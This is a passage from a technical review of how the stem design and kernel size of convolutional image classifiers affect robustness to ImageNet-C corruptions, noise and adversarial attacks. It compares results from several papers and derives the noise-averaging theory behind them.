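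Depthwise convolutions need so little computation that the new networks would have been much smaller than DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues therefore widened the stages from 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels to 96, 192, 384 and 768, and adjusted the number of blocks in the third stage. The resulting networks need 4.5 to 4.8 billion operations per image, compared with 4.6 billion for DeiT-S.

All of them were trained with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe, whose three extra regularizers are random erasing of image regions, stochastic depth (skipping random blocks during training) and repeated augmentation (several edited copies of one image in the same batch). With ResNet's usual stem, the four networks have mean corruption errors 4.9 to 7.3 points above DeiT-S's 42.8%. All five have clean accuracy between 79.6% and 80.0%, so clean accuracy can't explain the gap.

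### What happens as the patches grow

A patch stem is a convolution whose p×p-pixel kernel moves p pixels at a time. Wang and colleagues tested each network with patch stems of three sizes. The table shows mean corrupted error, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Block | ResNet stem | 4×4 patches | 8×8 patches | 16×16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 (79.7) | 51.2 (79.6) | 47.6 (79.9) | 44.3 (78.5) |
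| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 (80.0) | 48.8 (80.2) | 45.4 (79.8) | 42.5 (77.9) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.9 (79.7) | 48.9 (80.0) | 46.3 (79.8) | 43.9 (77.9) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 49.0 (79.6) | 48.6 (79.8) | 46.2 (79.6) | 43.8 (78.0) |

Patches of 4×4 pixels, the size ConvNeXt uses, raise the error by about a point in three of the networks and lower it by 0.4 points in the fourth. Each result comes from a single training run, so any one of these one-point changes could be luck, but there is no sign of a benefit. ConvNeXt-T's patch stem probably doesn't contribute to its low error of 41.6%. Swin-T also starts from 4×4 patches, which may partly explain why it does so much worse than DeiT-S.

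With 8×8 patches, corruption error falls by 1.6 to 2.8 points. This is the easiest result in the table to interpret because clean accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points.

With 16×16 patches, corruption error falls by 4.0 to 5.8 points, to between 42.5% and 44.3%. The average gap to DeiT-S shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.8, and none of these networks uses self-attention. But clean accuracy also falls by 1.2 to 2.1 points. On the line through the three ResNets in the previous section, a loss of that size would correspond to about 4 points more corruption error. Relative to that line, the patch stem therefore lowers corruption error by closer to 9 points than 5, although the line describes changes in model size and may not hold for changes of stem.

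On average across the four networks, the 16×16 stem makes 5.05 fewer errors per hundred corrupted images and about 1.7 more per hundred clean ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about a quarter of the images are corrupted, assuming the same mix of corruptions as in ImageNet-C.

Besides patch size, the columns differ in grid size and number of blocks. ResNet's stem produces a 56×56 grid, while a 16×16 patch stem produces a 14×14 grid. To end at 7×7 as ResNet does, Wang and colleagues removed the downsampling steps at the start of the second and third stages, so the first three stages all work on the 14×14 grid. A 3×3 kernel in the first stage then spans 48 pixels of the image instead of 12. They also added blocks to the third stage to keep the amount of computation constant. The gain might come entirely from the coarser grid or the extra blocks.

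### Convolutional stems as a control

A convolutional stem can produce the same coarse grid without cutting the image into patches. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed such stems for vision transformers, which are hard to train with patch stems. For a transformer of about DeiT-S's size, they stacked four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2, each followed by batch normalization and ReLU, and then added a 1×1 convolution. They removed one of the 12 transformer blocks to offset the extra computation.

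This small change made training much easier. The transformer's clean error was 20.9% instead of 23.3% after 100 epochs, and 18.6% instead of 19.6% after 400. With patch stems, replacing AdamW with SGD lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. With convolutional stems, the difference was much smaller, and under 0.2 points for larger models on long schedules. When Xiao and colleagues call the convolutional stem "more robust", they mean robust to the choice of optimizer and training settings.

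Wang and colleagues put a stem of this kind, again with four stride-2 convolutions, into their own four networks. Together, the convolutions shrink the image's height and width sixteenfold, so the blocks should receive the same 14×14 grid as with 16×16 patches. The table gives results for the ResNet stem, the convolutional stem and the 16×16 patch stem, in that order.

| Block | Mean corrupted error (%) | Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
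|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 / 48.4 / 44.3 | 10.6 / 16.2 / 17.0 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 / 46.2 / 42.9 | 10.8 / 16.9 / 17.4 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.9 / 48.4 / 43.9 | 12.9 / 16.6 / 17.0 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 49.0 / 49.0 / 43.8 | 12.1 / 16.4 / 16.2 |

(The inverted bottleneck with 16×16 patches has an error of 42.9% here and 42.5% in the earlier table. Wang and colleagues list both figures, presumably from two training runs.)

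The convolutional stem has little effect on corruption error. It lowers the error by 1.7 and 1.5 points in two networks, leaves it unchanged in a third and raises it by half a point in the fourth. The patch stem is better by 3.3 to 5.2 points in all four. The coarse grid and the extra blocks therefore explain only a small part of the gain, unless the convolutional stem also increases the error in some way that hides their benefit.

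On Stylized-ImageNet, by contrast, the convolutional stem accounts for almost all of the improvement. Average accuracy is 11.6% with the ResNet stem, 16.5% with the convolutional stem and 16.9% with patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that convolutional stems contribute little to robustness in general, which doesn't fit these figures. A more accurate reading is that the coarser grid, perhaps with the extra blocks, helps when textures have changed, while resistance to ImageNet-C's corruptions depends on something about the patches themselves.

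The convolutional stem's one clear advantage over 16×16 patches in these networks is clean accuracy, which is 1.1 to 1.8 points higher, at 79.1% to 79.9%. That is still slightly below the ResNet stem in all four cases, so replacing a ResNet stem with the convolutional stem does not improve clean accuracy.

### Why might large patches help with noise?

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, offer an explanation based on averaging. Suppose the stem simply averages the $k\times k$ pixels under its kernel. Each pixel holds a clean value $x_i$ plus noise $\eta_i$, and the noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The output is

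$$y=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k^2}x_i+\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k^2}\eta_i .$$

Variances of independent values add, and dividing a sum by $k^2$ divides its variance by $k^4$, so the noise in the output has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^4}\cdot k^2\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}.$$

Averaging the pixels in a 4×4 patch reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 4, and averaging a 16×16 patch reduces it by a factor of 16. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Ignoring the clipping of extreme values, averaging would reduce this to 0.095 with 4×4 patches and 0.024 with 16×16 patches.

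In Wang and colleagues' four networks, average corruption error falls as the stem's kernel covers more pixels: 49.4% for 4×4 patches (16 pixels), 48.7% for ResNet's 7×7 kernel (49 pixels), 46.4% for 8×8 patches (64 pixels) and 43.6% for 16×16 patches (256 pixels).

Max pooling is another weakness of ResNet's stem under noise, because the largest of several noisy values tends to be one that noise has pushed upwards. If nine equal values each receive noise with standard deviation σ, their maximum is too high by about 1.5σ on average, while their mean has no bias and a standard deviation of only σ/3. Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling in the stem with average pooling in ResNet-50s trained from scratch on five smaller datasets of pets, objects, aircraft, birds and cars. Test accuracy under Gaussian noise rose on all five, from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds.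 Patch stems have no max pooling, which could explain some of their benefit. It probably doesn't explain much of the benefit in Wang and colleagues' networks, because 4×4 patches and convolutional stems also lack max pooling and help little or not at all.

Averaging less easily explains the results for the convolutional stem. Its four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2 together cover 31×31 pixels, nearly four times the area of a 16×16 patch, yet its errors are higher. This may be because it applies activations before it has combined many pixels. Noise centred on zero cancels in an average, but if ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, the average settles at about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and further averaging can't remove that shift. A patch stem is linear, so the noise can cancel before it reaches an activation.

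### Do learned patch filters average?

Real stems learn their weights, and nothing forces those weights to form an average. Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the result to a wider class of filters, which they call low-pass because they pass slow changes across the image and suppress fine detail. The condition concerns the filter's frequency response $\widehat K_k(\omega)$, which measures how strongly a $k\times k$ filter passes a wave pattern of spatial frequency $\omega$. There must be positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$ such that, at every frequency,

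$$|\widehat K_k(\omega)|\le(1+\beta k\lVert\omega\rVert)^{-1-\delta}.$$

Under this condition the noise gain $\gamma(k)$, the ratio of noise energy per pixel after the filter to noise energy before it, satisfies

$$\gamma(k)=\sum_i w_i^2\le\frac{C}{k^2},$$

where the $w_i$ are the filter's weights and $C$ doesn't depend on $k$.

The proof rests on the fact that independent pixel noise has the same expected energy at every frequency. The condition confines the filter to frequencies within a distance of roughly $1/k$ from zero. Frequencies of an image form a plane, and a disc of radius $1/k$ has an area proportional to $1/k^2$, so the filter passes about that share of the noise. In symbols, with $r=\lVert\omega\rVert$ and the substitution $v=\beta kr$, the gain is at most a constant times

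$$\int_0^{\pi}\frac{r\,dr}{(1+\beta kr)^{2+2\delta}}\le\frac{1}{(\beta k)^2}\int_0^\infty\frac{v\,dv}{(1+v)^{2+2\delta}}=\frac{1}{2\delta(1+2\delta)(\beta k)^2}.$$

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the filter's passband narrows in proportion to $1/k$. A filter that meets this condition will suppress noise as $1/k^2$, but it is not known whether trained stems contain such filters. Kim and colleagues tested the condition on plain averages and on Gaussian kernels, which are low-pass by construction, but not on learned weights. Their simulation of the noise gain also used plain averages and gave the expected values, for example 0.0039 for k = 16.

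Learned filters can't all be close to plain averages. A 16×16 patch in three colours contains 768 numbers, which ViT-B turns into 768 features. If every filter were nearly an average, those features would convey little more than the patch's mean red, green and blue, and the network would have to recognize 1,000 classes from a 14×14 thumbnail. At least some filters have to pass finer detail, and they also pass noise at the same frequencies.

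A weaker form of the argument survives, because a filter doesn't need to be low-pass to gain from a large patch. Suppose a filter with weights $w_i$ looks for a pattern $s_i$. The ratio of signal power to noise power in its output is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_is_i\right)^2}{\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2}\le\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and the two sides are equal when the weights have the same shape as the pattern. A pattern of strength $a$ at every pixel of the patch gives $a^2k^2/\sigma^2$, which grows with the patch area whether the pattern is smooth or finely striped. Large patches thus make noise-resistant features possible, but a large filter can still put all its weight on a few pixels. A network with small patches could also combine neighbouring cells in later layers. It just has little reason to learn this from training images without noise.

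### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Only three of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruption types are noise, and averaging the pixels in a patch doesn't fully remove even those. ImageNet-C clips noisy values to the range from black to white, so a black pixel can only become brighter. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, black areas brighten by about 0.15 on average, however many pixels the stem combines. Impulse noise replaces up to 27% of the values with black or white. If the two are equally likely, this moves the patch mean up to 27% of the way towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast.

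Blur isn't random from pixel to pixel, so there is no random noise to cancel and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Low-pass filters should still help, because blur removes fine detail and features that don't depend on fine detail will change less. ImageNet-C's mildest defocus blur, with a disc of radius 3 pixels, mostly moves light around inside a 16×16 patch. The strongest has a radius of 10 pixels, so the disc is wider than the patch and mixes it with its neighbours. A network that ignores fine detail should also lose some accuracy on clean images, as the 16×16 stem does.

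Fog and brightness changes vary slowly across the image. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, the average over any patch rises by that amount too, so using a larger patch does not reduce the change.

The 16×16 stem very probably lowers error on some of the blur, weather or digital corruptions as well as on noise. Wang and colleagues report only averages over the 15 corruption types, and the stem lowers that average by 5 points. If the whole improvement came from the three noise types, error on those three would have to fall by about 25 points. These networks misclassify about 22% of clean images, so after a fall that large they would classify noisy images almost as well as clean ones, unless the original networks were exceptionally bad at noise. Results for each type would show whether the other corruptions the stem helps with are the ones that remove fine detail.

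### The same question in pretrained transformers

Kim and colleagues also tested pretrained transformers with different patch sizes. They added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.44 times the full pixel range, which is severe by ImageNet-C's standards. All the models below take 224×224 images.

| Model and training data | Patch size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) | Drop (points) |
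|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 8×8 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 |
| | 16×16 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 |
| | 32×32 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 16×16 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 16.9 |
| | 32×32 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 16.5 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 16×16 | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| | 32×32 | 76.0 | 57.1 | 18.9 |

In the first group, accuracy under noise falls and the drop from clean accuracy grows as the patches get larger. Elsewhere, the drop doesn't consistently grow with patch size. Kim and colleagues list 14 pairs of transformers that share size, resolution and training recipe and differ by one step in patch size. The model with smaller patches is more accurate under noise in all 14 pairs, but its drop is smaller in eight and larger in six.

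Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend large patches, because they judge a model by how many places it rises in a ranking of 1,174 models when noise is added. ViT-B rises 327 places with 32×32 patches but only 27 with 8×8 patches. The 32×32 model is therefore unusually good under noise for a model with its clean accuracy. The 8×8 model is still better for classifying noisy images, because its accuracy on them is 8.2 percentage points higher.

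These pairs are weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues than they seem, because the paired models use different amounts of computation. A 224×224 image yields 784 patches of 8×8 pixels, 196 of 16×16 and 49 of 32×32, and the transformer does the same work on each patch, so doubling the patch size removes at least three quarters of the computation in the blocks. Wang and colleagues added blocks to make up for this. In these pairs, the transformers with larger patches are weaker networks in general, and any resistance to noise has to offset that weakness before corruption error falls.

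The figures are evidence against a literal reading of Theorem 1. Averaging over 32×32 pixels would reduce the noise to 0.6–1.4% of the pixel range, which a viewer would barely notice. ViT-B with 32×32 patches still loses 15.4 points, so its features must retain far more noise than averages would.

A controlled experiment supports the theory better. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with stem kernels of different sizes on the same five small datasets, with five random starts each, and larger kernels raised accuracy under noise. This is good evidence that the theory holds for Gaussian noise, and they limit their conclusions to that. The ICML 2026 version of the paper is titled *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision: Key Architectural Secrets for Robust Models Against Gaussian Noise*.

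### Adversarial training reverses the result

Adversarial training trains a network on images that an attack has changed slightly to raise the network's error as much as possible. Usually, the attack can change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, often 4/255 of the full range. When networks are trained and tested on such images, convolutional stems do better than patch stems.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained three architectures with both a patch stem and a convolutional stem. ViT-S and an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which keeps a single grid size throughout, normally start from 16×16 patches. Their convolutional stem was the four-layer design of Xiao and colleagues, with layer normalization and GELU. ConvNeXt-T normally starts from 4×4 patches, and its convolutional stem had two 3×3 convolutions with stride 2. Singh and colleagues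 trained the networks against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and also tested them against attacks that limit the total squared change (ℓ2), which were not used in training. The table gives accuracy after 300 epochs, first with the patch stem and then with the convolutional stem.

| Network | Clean (%) | Per-pixel limit, as in training (%) | ℓ2 limit, new to the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
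| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 / 72.7 | 48.6 / 49.5 | 38.0 / 48.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0 / 70.2 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 36.6 / 49.2 |
| ViT-S | 69.2 / 72.5 | 44.0 / 48.1 | 37.5 / 50.4 |

The convolutional stem does better in every comparison, by 0.9 to 4.1 points on the familiar attack and by more than 10 on the new one. The advantage is smaller in larger networks. For ConvNeXt-B after 50 epochs, the two stems are nearly equal on the familiar attack (54.3% and 54.4%), and the convolutional stem leads by 1.5 points on the ℓ2 attack.

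*Robust Architectural Design Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) found a similar pattern with ResNet-50 and a faster form of adversarial training. Under attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel, accuracy was 30.6% with the usual ResNet stem, 31.7% with 4×4 patches and 33.1% with a convolutional stem that shrinks the image later. Letting the 4×4 windows overlap raised accuracy to 32.4% with a stride of 3, 32.8% with a stride of 2 and 33.2% with a stride of 1. Even without overlap, 4×4 patches beat the ResNet stem in this test, although they mostly did slightly worse than it on ImageNet-C.

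The averaging argument explains why large patches might lose their advantage against an attacker. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes a filter's output by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which is $\sigma/k$ for an average over a $k \times k$ patch. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, which changes the output by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. For an average, this is $\varepsilon$ at any patch size because the changes don't cancel.

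The averaging argument doesn't explain why convolutional stems do better. Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training, so the easier optimization that Xiao and colleagues found with convolutional stems may matter more, and the higher clean accuracies in the table fit that idea. Singh and colleagues call the large gains on the ℓ2 attack an open question. For a single averaging filter, the effect of the worst ℓ2 attack shrinks as the patch grows, just as the effect of random noise does, so the averaging argument would favour large patches.

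The adversarial experiments differ from Wang and colleagues' in both the training and the test, so they can't show which difference reverses the ranking. Testing the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C would show which one is responsible. If patch stems had lower error there, the better stem would depend on the kind of damage. If convolutional stems had lower error again, the benefit of large patches would depend on ordinary training.

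## Do larger convolution kernels lower corruption error?

A 16×16 patch stem also makes the 3×3 kernels that follow it cover more of the image, because they work on a coarser grid. Enlarging the kernels has the same effect without changing the stem. If DeiT-S resists corruption because self-attention reaches across the whole grid, a convolutional network with large enough kernels should gain much of the same resistance.

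### How far a feature reaches

The theoretical receptive field is the region of the input that can influence a feature. With $L$ layers of $k\times k$ kernels that move one cell at a time, it is $1+L(k-1)$ cells wide, so three 3×3 layers reach as far as one 7×7 layer. However, cells near the edge of the region have very little influence, so added depth may not fully replace larger kernels.

A simple case shows why. If all the weights in a kernel are equal, each layer spreads a cell's influence evenly over $k$ cells in each direction, like one step of a random walk with variance $(k^2-1)/12$. Variances add from layer to layer, so after $L$ layers the influence has a standard deviation of

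$$s=\sqrt{\frac{L\,(k^2-1)}{12}}\approx k\sqrt{\frac{L}{12}} .$$

The effective receptive field is the region with measurable influence on an output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this region fills only a fraction of the theoretical field and that influence within it approaches a bell curve. Fifteen 3×3 layers and one 31×31 layer both have a theoretical field 31 cells wide, but the standard deviation of influence is 3.2 cells for the fifteen layers and 8.9 cells for the single layer. Matching the single layer's standard deviation would take 120 layers of 3×3 kernels.

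Researchers measure the effective field with gradients, which indicate how much a feature would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) computes the gradient of a central feature with respect to each pixel, discards negative values and averages over many images. Ding, Zhang and colleagues made a similar measurement in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) on ResNets and on their RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31×31. The central square that contributed half of the total influence covered 3.5% of the image in ResNet-101 and 4.5% in the deeper ResNet-152. In RepLKNet, it covered 28.5% with 13×13 kernels and 41.4% with kernels of up to 31×31.

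### Making very large kernels trainable

Depthwise convolution limits the computation and weights that larger kernels add. When Ding and colleagues enlarged RepLKNet's kernels from 3×3 to between 13×13 and 31×31, depending on the stage, computation rose by 18.6% and the number of weights by 10.4%. Standard software ran depthwise layers with large kernels slowly, so the researchers wrote their own implementation, which cut the time for 24 layers of 31×31 kernels on a 32×32 grid from 735 to 97 milliseconds.

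Large kernels are also hard to train. In MobileNetV2, 13×13 kernels raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5%, but in a version without skip connections, they lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0%. Ding and colleagues suggest that skip connections let fine detail bypass the large kernels.

Another remedy is structural re-parameterization. During training, a small kernel runs in parallel with the large one, each followed by its own batch normalization, and the network adds their outputs. After training, batch normalization only multiplies by a fixed number $\gamma/\sigma$ and adds a constant, so the two branches collapse into one kernel:

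$$W=\frac{\gamma_{\text{large}}}{\sigma_{\text{large}}}W_{\text{large}}+\frac{\gamma_{\text{small}}}{\sigma_{\text{small}}}\,\mathrm{pad}(W_{\text{small}}),$$

where "pad" surrounds the small kernel with zeros. The finished network has the same layers as one trained without the extra branch. In MobileNetV2, going from 9×9 to 13×13 lowered clean accuracy slightly without the small branch (72.7% to 72.5%) and raised it slightly with one (73.1% to 73.2%).

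In *More ConvNets in the 2020s*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried even larger kernels in ConvNeXt-T. With its usual 7×7 kernels, ConvNeXt-T has a clean accuracy of 81.0% after 120 epochs. Their network, SLaK, replaces each large square kernel with two stripes, such as 51×5 and 5×51, plus a 5×5 kernel. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for the three ways of enlarging the kernel. The kernel sizes shown are for the first stage, and later stages use smaller ones.

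| Largest kernel | Enlarged directly | With a parallel small kernel | Two stripes and a 5×5 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31×31 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| 51×51 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| 61×61 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 81.4 |

According to *PeLK* (2024), enlarging a kernel from 7×7 to 51×51 multiplies its number of weights by 53 if it is a full square but only by 7.3 if it consists of stripes, although full squares gave better accuracy.

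UniRepLKNet, a later design from the RepLKNet line, uses several parallel kernels with gaps between their weights (Zhang, Ding and Yue, 2024, *Scaling Up Your Kernels*). These also merge into the large kernel after training, and they raised the clean accuracy of a network with 13×13 kernels from 81.4% to 81.6%. Not every layer needs a large kernel. With 27 blocks in the third stage, clean accuracy was 82.3% whether all of them had 13×13 kernels or only nine did and the rest had 3×3.

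All these figures are for clean images, but they matter for corruption error because a large kernel can perform badly due to how it was trained rather than how much of the image it covers.

### From 3×3 to 13×13 under one recipe

Wang and colleagues tried kernels 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 cells wide in their four depthwise networks. Larger kernels generally improved clean accuracy and robustness, but the gains levelled off towards the largest sizes. They published these results only as a plot, but their tables include pairs of networks that differ only in kernel size and the small adjustments that keep computation similar.

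The table shows mean corrupted error, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The larger kernel is 11×11, except in the plain inverted bottleneck, where Wang and colleagues used 7×7 because 11×11 made training unstable. The networks with a ResNet stem have one activation and one normalization layer per block, and those that split the image into patches have the usual three of each.

| Block | ResNet stem, 3×3 | ResNet stem, larger kernel | 16×16 patches, 3×3 | 16×16 patches, larger kernel |
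|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 49.3 (79.4) | 45.2 (80.4) | 44.3 (78.5) | 42.5 (79.0) |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.0 (80.4) | 46.7 (80.8) | 42.5 (77.9) | 41.1 (79.2) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 45.0 (80.5) | 42.9 (81.4) | 43.9 (77.9) | 43.7 (78.0) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 46.4 (80.5) | 43.6 (81.3) | 43.8 (78.0) | 43.7 (78.1) |

With the ResNet stem, the larger kernel lowers corruption error in all four networks, by 2.3 points on average. It also raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points on average. On the line through Bai and colleagues' three ResNets, corruption error falls by 2.4 points for each point of clean accuracy gained, so the rise in accuracy alone would predict a fall of 1.8 points. Most of the benefit is therefore what one would expect from a better classifier. The 16×16 patch stem, by contrast, lowered corruption error even though clean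 accuracy fell. The depthwise bottleneck gives the strongest evidence that the kernel has a separate effect, since its error falls by 4.1 points and the line predicts only 2.4.

The table's scores for the inverted bottleneck with a 3×3 kernel and a ResNet stem may be wrong. Wang and colleagues list the same five scores for a different network, which looks like a copying error. Without the pair that uses these scores, the average fall is 3.0 points and the line predicts 2.1.

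With 16×16 patches, the larger kernel lowers the error by only 0.9 points on average, less than the 1.2 points expected from the rise in clean accuracy. The average gain is zero when the patch-stem networks also have fewer activation and normalization layers. This is probably because larger kernels and patch stems both widen the area of the image that each convolution covers, so their benefits partly overlap. A 3×3 kernel after a 16×16 patch stem spans 48 pixels of the image, similar to the roughly 44 pixels that an 11×11 kernel spans in the first stage of a network with a ResNet stem.

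The inverted bottleneck with 16×16 patches and 3×3 kernels has an error of 42.5%, about the same as DeiT-S at 42.8%. Wang and colleagues' claim that a much larger kernel is necessary for robustness is therefore too strong.

### Re-parameterized Robust-ResNets

Wang and colleagues also added parallel small kernels to their finished Robust-ResNets, at the sizes of DeiT-S and the larger DeiT-B. The table gives mean corrupted error in per cent, without and then with re-parameterization.

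| Block | Size of DeiT-S | Size of DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 42.3 / 41.1 | 38.8 / 38.6 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 42.1 / 42.0 | 35.5 / 35.4 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 40.9 / 41.4 | 35.1 / 34.5 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 41.6 / 38.1 | 35.6 / 34.9 |

The fall from 41.6% to 38.1% is the only large one. Three runs of that network without re-parameterization averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the fall is well outside the usual variation between runs. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.9% to 80.7%, which accounts for about half of the fall on the ResNet line. At the larger size, the same block gained only 0.7 points. The rise from 40.9% to 41.4% in another network is small enough to be chance. Re-parameterization also made it possible to train the inverted bottleneck with 11×11 kernels, but its error hardly changed.

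Re-parameterization merges the small branch into the large kernel after training, so these gains come from better training of the same layers. A large kernel that shows no benefit may just be badly trained, and a sweep of kernel sizes without re-parameterization probably underestimates the benefit of the largest ones.

### Replacing 31×31 kernels with 3×3

Chen and colleagues report a much larger effect. They replaced all the large kernels in RepLKNet-31B with 3×3 kernels and trained the new network, RepLKNet-3B, with the same augmentation and schedule. Mean accuracy over all 19 corruption types at severity 5 fell from 49.2% to 39.1%.

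The two networks may not have had the same training data. RepLKNet-31B was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and its scores in this comparison match those in the rest of the paper. Chen and colleagues don't name the pretraining data for RepLKNet-3B, the 3×3 version, but they state in their limitations section that they ran the kernel-size ablations on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class dataset. If those ablations include RepLKNet-3B, the drop of 10.1 points reflects the difference in training data as well as kernel size.

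Other results suggest that the training data could matter a lot. Ding and colleagues trained networks with both kernel sizes on ImageNet-1K alone for 120 epochs, and clean accuracy was only one point higher with kernels of up to 31×31 (83.1%) than with 3×3 kernels (82.1%). Chen and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet-1K with five kernel sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Kernel | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
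|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.2 | 28.9 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |
| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.7 | 31.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T sweep, going from 3×3 to 31×31 kernels adds 5.0 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on ImageNet-R. Most of the gains appear by 13×13, and clean accuracy rises with them. In the RepLKNet comparison, the same change adds 14.8 and 11.0 points. A larger network might benefit more from large kernels, but pretraining on ImageNet-21K may also explain some of the difference, since it raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by almost 17 points in Pinto and colleagues' figures. The ConvNeXt-T sweep isolates the effect of kernel size better, but Chen and colleagues do not report ImageNet-C results for it.

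Their comparison of pretrained networks also gives little reason to go far beyond 7×7.

| Network | Kernel | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-r152×4 | 3×3 | 85.4 | 39.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 31×31 | 85.2 | 49.2 |
| ViT-B | none (attention) | 84.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-L | none (attention) | 85.2 | 49.9 |

ConvNeXt-B's corruption error is four points lower than RepLKNet-31B's, though its kernels are less than a quarter as wide. BiT, a large ResNet with 3×3 kernels, has much higher corruption error than both at similar clean accuracy, which is consistent with 3×3 kernels being too small. But the networks also differ in other ways, such as their stems, normalization and training recipes, so neither comparison in the table isolates the effect of kernel size.

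### Why RepLKNet ties with ViT-L on one score and beats it on another

At severity 5, ViT-L and RepLKNet-31B are nearly equal, at 49.9% and 49.2%. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues list mCEs of 45.5 for ViT-L and 36.5 for RepLKNet-31B, a nine-point lead for the convolutional network. Both results could be right because they cover different severities, but the two networks also have the same clean accuracy. To produce such different mCEs, RepLKNet-31B would need an average error of about 23% at severities 1 to 4, against 32% for ViT-L, and then lose its whole lead at severity 5.

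More likely, 36.5 is a plain average of errors and the other figures in the list are true mCEs. *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* (Finder, Amoyal and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for the same networks. ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet-1K, has a mean corrupted error of 36.6% and an mCE of 46.8. At that ratio, a mean corrupted error of 36.5% for RepLKNet-31B would correspond to an mCE of about 46.7, slightly worse than ViT-L's 45.5. RepLKNet-31B is also slightly worse than ViT-L at severity 5.

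The published figures for ConvNeXt also suggest that RepLKNet-31B's reported mCE of 36.5 may be a mistake. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports an mCE of 43.1 for ConvNeXt-B and 40.2 for ConvNeXt-L, both pretrained on the larger collection and using 384×384 images. If the 36.5 were correct, RepLKNet-31B would be well ahead of both, yet it trails ConvNeXt-B at severity 5. Chen and colleagues state that they followed Hendrycks and Dietterich's method for the mCE, so the mistake is only inferred from the other numbers. Because the figure is in doubt, the nine-point lead is weak evidence for large kernels.

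Finder and colleagues' results also suggest that Wang and colleagues' scores are plain averages. Finder and colleagues report a mean corrupted error of 41.6% and an mCE of 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T. Wang and colleagues' score for the same model is 41.6, which matches the mean corrupted error.

### A global view from small kernels

Finder and colleagues designed a layer that covers the whole grid without a huge kernel. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into a half-size map of local averages and three half-size maps of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The layer splits the averages again, up to five times, applies small kernels at every level and combines the results. With $\ell$ levels, a $k\times k$ kernel spans $2^\ell k$ cells per side, while the number of weights grows only linearly with $\ell$.

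They replaced ConvNeXt's 7×7 convolutions with this layer and trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 7×7 | 82.1 | 41.6 | 53.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, wavelet layer | 82.5 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 7×7 | 83.8 | 36.6 | 46.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, wavelet layer | 84.1 | 35.6 | 45.6 |

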